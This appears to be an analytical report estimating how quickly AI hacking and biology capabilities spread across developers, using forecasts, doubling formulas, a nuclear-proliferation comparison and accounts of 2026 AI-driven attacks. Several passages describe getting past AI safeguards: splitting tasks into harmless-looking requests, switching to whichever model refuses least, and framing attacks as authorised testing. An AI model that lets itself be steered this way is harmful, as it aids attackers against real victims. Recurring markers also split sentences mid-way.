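Anthropic had a financial interest in the subject. It had announced plans to become a public company one day before its post, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026). The post also advertises Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws, and fear of other companies' models probably helps sell it. But the forecast implies that Anthropic's lead will be short, which is awkward for a company seeking investors.

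Some companies that claim to have caught up wouldn't count towards "many". The Japanese company Sakana AI said its Fugu Ultra system stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Mythos Preview on tests of engineering, science and reasoning, SC Media reported in summer 2026. Fugu Ultra passes work between several models and switches to another when one becomes unavailable. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that Sakana can train such a model itself.

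Security companies have mostly forecast when attackers would get access to capable models, which requires only one developer to release such a model openly. In April 2026, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor said there were "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Palo Alto Networks (2026), another security firm, predicted that same month that attackers would gain access within six months.

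Both forecasts were fairly accurate. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Stamos had specified bug finding, and in Z.ai's own tests GLM-5.3 matched an Anthropic model newer than Mythos Preview at that task. Stamos also said that every ransomware gang would then be able to find and use new flaws cheaply without leaving traces for the police, but there is no evidence yet that this has happened.

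Palo Alto Networks shortened its forecast in May. *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026) gave organisations three to five months before "AI-driven exploits start to become the new norm". That period ended between 13 August and 13 October. The firm had some direct evidence, as it had just scanned more than 130 of its own products and disclosed 75 security issues, most of them found by frontier AI models. It was also selling a service to protect customers from this threat.

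AI-driven attacks had certainly become more common by October, though it is hard to say whether they were the norm. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* describes a criminal who used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and another hacker whose AI tool attacked hundreds of organisations. It also cites Google researchers who found that the monthly number of publicly disclosed software flaws had doubled during the year. Sundararajan's *Black October* lists several serious incidents between 17 and 22 October, just after Klarich's deadline.

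But these events are weak evidence of how many developers have dangerous models. Much of the rise in disclosures came from defenders. Researchers using OpenAI's models helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Claude apparently helped find many of the 1,400 flaws that Microsoft fixed in its largest ever update. Attackers also used closed models. One group attacked more than 400 financial targets in Latin America with models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot, according to Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe*.

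Governments have been vaguer. In a joint warning on 22 June, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies said they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They didn't mention how many developers would have such models or whether the public would get them. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* nevertheless reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year.

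The agencies' wording is too vague to judge as right or wrong. CyberScoop's version is more specific, and the release of GLM-5.3 fits it fairly well. However, CyberScoop's examples included Fable 5, a later and probably stronger model than Mythos Preview. The same article quotes Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, as saying China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier AI. Less than eight weeks later, a Chinese developer had roughly matched the best American models of April at hacking, but not those of August.

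Experts have both overestimated and underestimated how quickly other developers catch up. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, told SC Media that frontier models become open-weight "in a few weeks", but the measured lags are several months. In the same article, Drew Dennison of Semgrep, a company that tests code for flaws, said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. That was a fair description of GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 came close by mid-August.

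| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Prediction | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos, in Platformer | April | Open-weight models catch up in finding bugs | October 2026 | Right for April's frontier, over a month early |
| Palo Alto Networks | April | Attackers gain access | October 2026 | Right, over a month early |
| Klarich | 13 May | AI-driven exploits start to become the norm | August–October 2026 | Roughly right, but vague |
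| Anthropic | 2 June | "Many other" companies have Mythos-class models | December 2026 – June 2027 | Open; two others so far |
| Five Eyes agencies, in NSA | 22 June | Frontier models transform attack and defence | "Months" | Too vague to score |

Forecasts of *damage* have a weaker record so far. On 10 April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said in a remark quoted by Lambert that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anyone has been able to download a roughly similar model since about the end of August. Shortly after October, Big Technology judged that no hack had yet brought down a major institution. But two months is a short test, and attackers may need time to learn how to use what they have. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people at a small conference in October expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to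 12 months, which means between April and October 2027.

### Forecasts about biology and catastrophe

In May 2025, Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, expected "first just a few, then considerably more" developers to match Claude Opus 4 in biology. He gave no dates, but noted that a handful of developers can often match a new system within months. About two months later, OpenAI treated a model as High in biology. No third developer has since said its models have crossed a similar threshold, but most have published too little for anyone to know how many have matched Claude Opus 4.

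The most detailed published dates are for the first crossing of each biological threshold and come from *AI and Biological Risk*, a Forecasting AI Futures blog post written in the second half of 2025.

| What a model can do | Median forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts obtain and use known biological weapons | Already passed | OpenAI had said that o3 could help experts plan this |
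| Help novices do the same | Late 2025 | OpenAI treated models as High from July 2025, as a precaution; Anthropic declared CB-1 reached in September 2026 |
| Help experts develop new biological weapons | Late 2026 | Neither company has declared this |
| Help novices develop new biological weapons | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

The forecast for novices looks accurate if a developer's precautionary declaration counts as a crossing. If a crossing requires a proven benefit in the laboratory, the forecast was too early, since the trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit. The same ambiguity affected forecasting platforms. The post quotes a 37 percent chance that Anthropic would announce a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, by the end of 2025. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards in May of that year, but only as a precaution.

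The late-2026 date for helping experts seems to have been too early because the author had little evidence about expert work in biology and relied on evidence about software instead. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes about half the time. If that length doubled every four months, models would manage eight-hour tasks by April 2026 and do so reliably by December.

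Software progress was slightly faster than this. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that its newest model has crossed the threshold for new biological weapons. The author had warned that software was a very weak proxy for biology, and so far that warning has proved more accurate than the predicted date.

Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks between 2025 and 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*. The experts gave a 21 percent chance of a catastrophe from cyberattacks, weapons or other means of mass harm if organisations stay on their present course. That is about 4.6 percent a year, assuming the risk is the same in each of the five years.

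But the survey's definition of a catastrophe is broad. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would $100 billion in financial losses with no deaths, which a very bad year of cybercrime might conceivably cause.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a narrower question about the risk of a biological catastrophe, defined as more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage caused by people. Biologists put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 2.3 percent if models could, among other things, help a tenth of non-experts synthesise influenza. Experienced forecasters' estimates rose from 0.38 to 3 percent. Both surveys asked about harm, so their answers don't show how many developers would have dangerous models.

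### An estimate for hacking

A rough estimate of the 24th crossing needs only the present number of developers, N, and the time it takes that number to double, T. The wait is

t = T × log₂(24/N)

because log₂(24/N) is the number of doublings needed to get from N to 24. With four developers and a doubling every six months, the wait is about 15 months. With a doubling every year, it is about 31 months.

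The low count of developers with models that can hack at Mythos Preview's level is three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai. That count would have to double three times to reach 24. The high count, eleven, would have to double slightly more than once.

The doubling time is harder to choose. Here are the growth rates implied by the counts available so far.

| Level reached | Growth in developers | Period | Average doubling time |
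|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking level | 1 to 3 | 4 months, to August 2026 | 2.7 months |
| The same, with no known crossing since | 1 to 3 | 8 months, to December 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-5's general ability | 1 to 8 | 9 months | 3 months |
| Training compute on GPT-4's scale | 1 to 12 | 27 months | 7.5 months |
| More training compute than GPT-3 | 1 to 29 | About 4 years | 10 months |

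Average growth is slower in the longer records, which makes sense because the developers with the most money and skill arrive first and the rest have further to go. A doubling time of three months might describe the next half-year but is very unlikely to last until the developer count reaches 24.

However, the two longest records measure compute rather than ability. Any given ability takes less compute each year, so developers probably reach an ability faster than they reach the amount of compute that first produced it. A doubling time of six months to a year seems reasonable, with two years as a slow case.

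| Developers past the level now | Doubling every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | June 2028 | December 2029 | December 2032 |
| 4 | March 2028 | July 2029 | February 2032 |
| 6 | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2030 |
| 11 | June 2027 | January 2028 | March 2029 |

Starting from six developers instead of three brings the date forward by one doubling time, T, but doubling T doubles the whole wait. Learning how quickly smaller developers follow would therefore usually improve the estimate more than finding one or two unreported crossings of the threshold.

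The estimate also changes with the threshold. Only OpenAI has declared that a model passed its Critical threshold for hacking. Starting from one developer, the formula gives March 2029 if the number of developers doubles every six months and July 2031 if it doubles every year.

At the other extreme, dozens of developers may already pass a very low bar. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find bugs, gave eight models code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. All eight spotted the flaw, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, and one of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. But AISLE had shown them where to look. The actual attack also had to fit more than 1,000 bytes into a space of about 304. Mythos did this by splitting the data across 15 network requests. None of the eight models proposed that, though they suggested other approaches.

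The formula has a more basic weakness, which is that it assumes growth never stops. Suppose that only K developers will ever be able and willing to build such a model, and that growth slows as the count approaches K. A standard logistic curve then gives

t = T × log₂[24(K − N) / N(K − 24)]

where T is the doubling time while the count is still far below K. Starting from three developers, with T at six months, the 24th crossing takes 20 months if K is 100, 23 months if K is 50 and 31 months if K is 30. If K is 24 or less, it never happens.

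K is unknown and can change. Falling training costs raise it. An open release may lower it and could stall the count of developers, because a security firm that wants a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 can now download GLM-5.3 instead of developing its own.

Still, developers who follow in order to sell programming models will reach Mythos Preview's level whether or not they want a hacking model. A reasonable central estimate is that the 24th developer will reach it around the end of 2028, with a range from late 2027 to 2032. This estimate is a judgment based on short records, and the range is meant to cover only cases in which growth doesn't stop.

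The two compute records give similar dates without using the count of three. If developers reached Mythos-level hacking at the average pace they reached GPT-4's scale of compute, their number would grow from one to 24 in early 2029. At the pace for GPT-3's scale, it would reach 24 in early 2030.

### A much less certain estimate for biology

The older biology threshold is the level at which OpenAI first treated a model as High, in July 2025. Two developers have declared that their models have reached it, but probably at least eight have if general ability is a fair guide to ability in biology. The high estimate is again eleven.

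| Developers past the level now | Doubling every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | September 2028 | July 2030 | February 2034 |
| 8 | September 2027 | July 2028 | February 2030 |
| 11 | June 2027 | January 2028 | March 2029 |

The table's middle estimate is July 2028, slightly earlier than the central estimate for hacking. The earlier date isn't evidence that dangerous help with biology is spreading faster, because the biology threshold is nine months older and OpenAI set it at the point where it could not rule out danger. Any date from 2027 to the mid-2030s is plausible because nobody has measured how quickly other developers follow in biology.

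The formula can't give a date for proven help to novices in the laboratory because the count for that is still zero, and data on hacking can't make up for it.

The threshold for helping experts create new biological weapons has the same problem, since neither company has declared a crossing, so any estimate has to assume a date for the first one. If it came at the end of 2027 and others followed at the average pace of the two compute records, the 24th crossing would come between late 2030 and late 2031. A capability that needs special biological data or extensive laboratory testing would probably spread more slowly.

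### Why Kennedy's nuclear forecast failed

President John F. Kennedy made a similar forecast about nuclear weapons. At a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had them, he said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 there were about seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which had tested a device the year before. Today there are nine.

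The doubling formula would also have failed for nuclear weapons. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and France became the fourth nuclear power in February 1960, so the number of nuclear powers doubled about every 7.3 years. At that rate there would have been 24 by about 1979. Even linear growth of one country every five years would give about 17 today.

One obstacle was the need for enriched uranium or plutonium, since making either takes large plants that are difficult to build and hide. A country that obtains the designs still has most of the work left to do. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and of the three only North Korea has built a bomb.

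This obstacle is much weaker for AI models. Chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, and American export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train large models. But a finished model can be copied in full at almost no cost, and developers who don't have a rival model's weights can still distill it, which means asking it a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA (2026) and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

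Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons also decided against it. Sweden and Switzerland abandoned their programmes. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their work. A nuclear weapon is expensive, has no civilian customers and may frighten neighbouring countries into building their own.

AI developers have the opposite incentive. Platformer points out that Mythos's dangerous abilities came from general improvements that every other leading developer is also pursuing, not from training specifically in hacking. A company can therefore cross the hacking threshold while trying to build a better programming assistant. The commercial incentive is probably weaker in biology.

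American protection has a partial equivalent in AI. A company or government that can rent a frontier model, or download an open-weight one, has less reason to train its own. That depends on continued access. France built its own bomb partly because it doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend French ones. In 2026 the American government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Sakana now advertises its system as free from the risk of export controls. More such restrictions might keep the strongest models from some buyers but also give those buyers a reason to support new developers at home.

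Governments also worked to prevent what Kennedy feared. He had warned of what would happen if arms-control efforts failed, and five years later countries began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries eventually promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. No comparable treaty covers AI models. Such a treaty could slow the growth in the number of developers, particularly if it controlled the large computing clusters needed for training. But it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, whereas South Africa was able to dismantle its six bombs.

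The nuclear case is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that the number of developers will plateau, especially because of chip restrictions or companies choosing to use someone else's model. For hacking at Mythos Preview's level, the chance that the count stays below 24 through 2035 is perhaps one in ten, because programming models are so useful and matching a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. The chance could be several times higher for new biological weapons, because far fewer companies need a model with that ability and governments have more time to act before the first one exists.

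## How much does the danger grow as more developers have the capability?

It takes only one careless developer to put a dangerous model into the wrong hands, so the risk should grow with the number of developers. Suppose that each of n developers has the same chance p of a serious failure in any year. A thief might copy its weights, attackers might get past its safeguards, or it might publish a model that it should have kept closed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all n developers avoid one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

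1 − (1 − p)^n

| Each developer's yearly chance of failure (p) | 3 developers | 12 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 6% | 11% | 17% |
| 2% | 6% | 22% | 38% | 52% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 92% | 98% |

Nobody has measured p, and the answer depends heavily on it. Thirty-six developers with a p of 0.5 percent pose less total risk than twelve with a p of 2 percent.

The risk also builds up over time. If a capability spreads from three developers to 24 in two years at a steady rate of growth, they will have held it for a combined total of about 20 years. If each developer has a 2 percent chance of failure per year, the chance of at least one failure before the 24th developer gets the capability is about one in three.

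Even careful developers have some chance of failing to prevent misuse. In September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack several technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. People did as little as 10 to 20 percent of the work. A commentator in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) thinks the attackers got past the safeguards by splitting the job into small requests that looked harmless.

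### Shared failures, careless developers and open releases

Developers' failures aren't independent, because attackers can try the same trick on many models. Many hackers used a free program called ARTEX in autumn 2026. It relies on outside models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and several Chinese developers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Its users can switch to whichever model refuses least.

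Developers and their customers also depend on some of the same software. Sundararajan reports that on 21 October 2026, attackers compromised a version of LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to many companies' models. That version was quarantined within hours.

Suppose that half of each developer's 2 percent risk comes from a shared cause that would affect every developer at once, and the other half from its own mistakes. With 24 developers, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one failure in a year from 38 percent to 22 percent. But it also makes the worst year much worse, because the shared cause would make all 24 fail together.

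The developers also differ in how careful they are. If 23 developers each have a 0.5 percent chance of failure and one has a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one failure is 38 percent, about the same as for 24 developers at 2 percent each. Removing all 23 careful developers would lower it only to 30 percent. The number of developers still matters, because any newcomer might be careless. If one developer in ten is careless, a group of three has a 27 percent chance of including at least one careless developer, and a group of 24 has a 92 percent chance.

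The formula also counts all failures equally, although their effects differ enormously. A developer can cut off someone who misuses its closed model, and a thief may keep stolen weights to himself, but a careless open release can't be undone. After such a release, another developer's failure at the same capability level adds little danger, except perhaps by making available a model that is cheaper or easier to run.

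*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed, that progress in open-weight models had already made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos. With GLM-5.3 released, this is probably true for hacking at Mythos Preview's level. It may also be true for the older biology threshold, because the open-weight GLM-5.2 is probably past it if biology skill follows general ability.

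The weakest-link argument therefore applies mainly to abilities that no open-weight model has yet, such as hacking at the level OpenAI calls Critical or giving expert help with new biological weapons.

### From access to harm

Someone with a dangerous model still needs the intent to cause harm, and the skill, materials and luck to overcome any defences. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about any malicious use of an AI system: whether the system can do it at all, how well it does it, and whether people actually use it that way. For hacking, the answer to the third question is yes, since criminals and spies use models in real attacks. In biology, most of the evidence is about the first two.

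*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much an AI model might add to the risk that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate is for a hypothetical model that, in a randomised trial, would enable an extra 10 percent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. The model would also help produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory.

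| Step | Without such a model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make the virus, out of 150,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Science and engineering graduates who could, out of 20 million | 200,000 | 2.2 million |
| Other people who could, out of 200 million | 200,000 | 2 million |
| People who could do it without being caught or stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| People who would try in a given year, per million | 0.01–0.3 | 0.02–0.3 |
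| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Deaths if it happens | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the estimated risk rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti thinks the people who gain the ability are less likely to use it than trained biologists. Almost nobody in any group would try to use it, and a model that teaches laboratory skills doesn't by itself give people a motive.

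These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly risk with the model is 0.15 to 13 percent, so the low end equals his central estimate without it. The six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower median estimates of 0.1 percent a year without the model and 0.6 percent with it. If AI or other tools also helped attackers discover new viruses, he puts expected deaths at 50,000 a year, with a range from 3,000 to nearly a million.

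The biologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a similar increase for a broader set of attackers. This supports Righetti's figures only modestly, because the institute also helped him run his own survey.

Righetti's model has no term for the number of developers. That number matters only because it affects the chance that people can get a dangerous AI model without safeguards. Suppose several developers have such an AI model, each has a 2 percent yearly chance of a failure that lets anyone use it, and any failure happens at the start of the year. The chance of an epidemic that year is about 0.20 percent with three developers and about 0.48 percent with 24, so eight times as many developers make the risk about two and a half times as high. After an open release, the risk stays at 1.0 percent however many developers there are.

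That comparison overstates the present danger, because nobody has shown that any existing model passes Righetti's first test. The only randomised laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear benefit for novices. Righetti's estimates also leave out states and larger groups, which have more skill and money and may need less help from a model.

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, and far more people want to hack than to carry out a biological attack, because theft and extortion pay. A model that is better at hacking should therefore lead to harm much sooner than one that is better at biology.

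### What followed the release of GLM-5.3

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested what an attacker with modest resources could do with GLM-5.3. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working file-stealing attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

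Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an attacker could in principle keep up for about $1,000 a week. Z.ai and the other companies that ran the model for Epoch never blocked the work.

But the researchers are skilled, and they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google Chrome and failed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also depended on a previously unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it, which should make further attacks of this kind harder. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

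In the same month, researchers disclosed so many serious flaws that people in the industry called it "Black October". Two flaws in PHP were the most alarming. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, gave website owners 18 hours' notice that a fix was coming, but somebody accidentally released a video of the attack more than 12 hours before the fix was due. Others used AI to work out the details, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, and several European governments took websites offline. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands before the leak to millions after it.

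Defenders had found both flaws. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's models and Google's Wiz used its own, so there is no sign that GLM-5.3 helped find them. Other researchers found critical flaws in GitLab, a tool for software developers, and in Java, a programming language. They probably used AI, according to Hindustan Times. The Indian company eMudhra, which had issued encryption keys so short that they were nearly worthless, said AI was "possibly" used to find them.

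Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a disclosed flaw isn't an attack, but online lists of the month's disasters mixed the two. They also included a compromise of the backup program AOMEI Backupper that ran from April to July, before GLM-5.3 came out.

But there were many real attacks, and ARTEX provides the clearest evidence of AI's part in them. A Chinese security engineer released it in July for authorised testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. The FBI warned on 13 November that hackers had used it around the world since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The engineer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies kept spreading.

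Most of the cases in this table come from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

| Target | Reported result | AI's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise, a backup service | More than 2,250 attempted break-ins, at least 162 successful | ARTEX |
| Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed | ARTEX with Claude Code |
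| More than 90 organisations, attacked by a South Korean gang | About 8.2 million records stolen | Mostly ARTEX |
| More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised | ARTEX |
| Refrigeration in French supermarkets | Refrigeration knocked out | Unconfirmed |
| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | $6 billion stolen | Not established |

Accounts of these attacks differ. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the ConnectWise attackers gained access to all 2,250 customers and that Vapor Panda, the Chinese espionage group behind the fourth case, breached about 140 targets in 11 days. If the lower figures are right, most attempts failed, but a failed attempt takes an attacker very little effort when software carries it out.

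The FBI has blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, but this doesn't establish whether the thieves used AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 12 November that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the French attack. There is no public evidence for this. Bessent offered none, and Chinese state media denied the claim, according to *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a little-known political website. Security researchers built working attacks on the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes with $6 of AI use, according to the Center for AI Safety. That makes Bessent's claim plausible, but it answers only the first of Goldstein and Sastry's questions.

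Investigators who examined attackers' copies of ARTEX mostly found Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models. The FBI attributed their popularity to their price, their ability and their lack of visible safeguards when the user describes an attack as authorised testing. ARTEX can also use GLM models, but they don't seem to be the main ones. Much of the autumn's hacking may therefore have come from models below Mythos Preview's level, directed by a good program, and a count of developers past a high threshold would not capture this danger.

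Attackers also used closed models, including Claude Code in the attacks on the South Korean banks. Amazon found that ARTEX users were stealing the credentials companies use to pay for AI models, then using those credentials to fund the search for more.

Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is fairly weak evidence that nobody had used the model in such an attack, because Z.ai has no records of what people do with downloaded weights.

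The best evidence on the overall volume of attacks is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, published in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Most reported large increases in October, many between 30 and 100 percent. The consultancy Kroll reported 72 percent more incidents than in October 2025 and Booz Allen Hamilton 27 percent more, while Sophos and Huntress saw no change. Rapid7 reported 41 percent more incidents, but the number of severe ones stayed level.

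The firms used different baselines and sell help to victims, so the survey is a rough guide at best. It also can't separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from the effects of ARTEX, better closed models, or the publicity around the PHP flaws. Still, so many firms reported increases that a real rise seems likely.

The survey also suggests that harm could grow faster than the number of attacks. Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps companies recover from break-ins, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Once such firms are at capacity, each further victim waits longer for help. Criminals can also have more work than they can handle. When one company tried to pay a ransomware gang, the gang replied that it was too busy and would get back to them.

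### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". In September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

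Lambert thought the alarm was exaggerated. In his 6 October post, where he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine", he pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month with little evidence of any great change. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have caused more incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing trends rather than suddenly increased the risk. He also said that people who warned about open-weight models had in effect made a testable prediction of unprecedented harm, which he expected to fail.

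The timing weakens this argument. From April to the end of August, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave vetted defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If the model's weights had leaked in April, attackers would have been searching for those flaws at the same time. Experience with GLM-5.3 is therefore only partial evidence of what would have happened with an open Mythos.

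On 30 October, after the PHP flaws and the Binance theft, Lambert accepted that he should have explained what he meant by "fine" and given more credit to people who had reasonably predicted a period of instability. He now expected that the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works, but he still thought people would muddle through.

He had already been less dismissive of this danger than of earlier ones. In April, his Interconnects post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called an open model at Mythos's level a more nuanced case than previous scares, because the risk to computer systems was less hypothetical.

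The evidence up to early December fits "acceleration" better than disaster. Most of the surveyed firms saw more attacks, but Rapid7 did not see more severe ones, and none of the attacks in the table caused damage on a national scale. But three months is a short test. Attackers may still be learning to use the models, and a single successful attack on a power grid or payment system could change this assessment.

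### Does wide access help defenders?

The same search for flaws can serve attack or defence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations, including users of Mythos Preview, disclosed. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. Some of the rise probably came from extra spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models.

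Some evidence also suggests that defenders can run out of flaws to find. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If this is typical of well-checked software, defenders who search early could leave attackers with much less to find, even if both have the same model.

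Wide access is useful because so many people need to defend software. A volunteer who maintains a small program is unlikely to get into a restricted scheme such as Glasswing, but can download an open-weight model and run it on private code. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness exposes problems and makes technology safer. It presents the July attack on Hugging Face as an example of open models making defence easier. The writer also thinks closed developers are lobbying to hold back cheaper competitors. That is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't tell us how dangerous the models are.

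Finding a flaw is often easier than getting everyone to install the fix. Major browsers could quickly block eMudhra's bad keys, for example, but many Linux systems needed a software update and some tools on Apple computers needed manual repair. The first PHP fix left out older versions of the language, and volunteers were doing much of the work. ARTEX is especially good at attacking neglected systems, such as old services and suppliers' websites, whose owners are the least likely to scan or update them.

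Some industry leaders now doubt that patching can keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that he no longer expected people to be able to fix every bug and that defence would need a different approach. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, said there wouldn't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking*. Both companies sell models for defence, so they benefit from such warnings. But Epoch, which tests models but doesn't sell them, had reached a similar view in June. It expected that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, people would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

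Once models with a given level of hacking ability are openly available, more developers reaching that level may add little danger, and could even reduce it if their competition makes good defensive tools cheaper. The main danger from having more developers is at the next level of ability. With 24 developers close behind the leader, defenders probably have less time before one of them publishes a model at that level that attackers can use.

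The case for wide access is much weaker in biology. A vaccine can't be sent out like a software update. A model might speed up its design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread. The people best placed to stop an attack, including DNA suppliers, health agencies and the police, are also far fewer than those who maintain software, so developers could give them a powerful biology model without giving it to everyone else. An open release would add relatively little to their defences, while on Righetti's estimates a sufficiently capable model could give hundreds of thousands more people the means to attempt an attack.

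## How does the time available compare with the time institutions take to build?

Defenders had less than five months between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the open release of a model with roughly the same hacking ability. California's SB 53, one of the faster AI laws, took a year to go from a bill to binding rules. A government that starts writing a law when a dangerous model appears will probably finish after the capability has spread.

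### How much time defenders can use

Toner's adaptation buffer runs from a capability's appearance at the frontier to its wide availability, though she adds that it can begin earlier, once people can clearly forecast the capability. She thought this had already happened for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. OpenAI wrote this about Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025.

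Defenders can't use any time that passes before they hear about a danger. What they can use is

usable time = date of wide availability − date on which the danger becomes publicly known

Suppose a company builds a dangerous model in January and announces it in April, and another company releases an equally capable open-weight model in August. The capability took seven months to spread, but the public had only four months to prepare. If the first company had waited until July to announce the model, the public would have had one month. A convincing forecast the previous October would have given the public ten months.

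Secrecy may also slow followers, but probably not by much for hacking, since they are already working on the programming ability that hacking depends on.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle in which people assess a risk, compare possible responses, and then carry out the best ones and check whether they work. If one cycle takes longer than the usable time, the capability spreads before the defences are ready.

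The start of the cycle depends on where the information comes from. A government that makes companies register large training runs may learn about a danger before the model exists. Tests before release come later, and incident reports come only after someone has been harmed.

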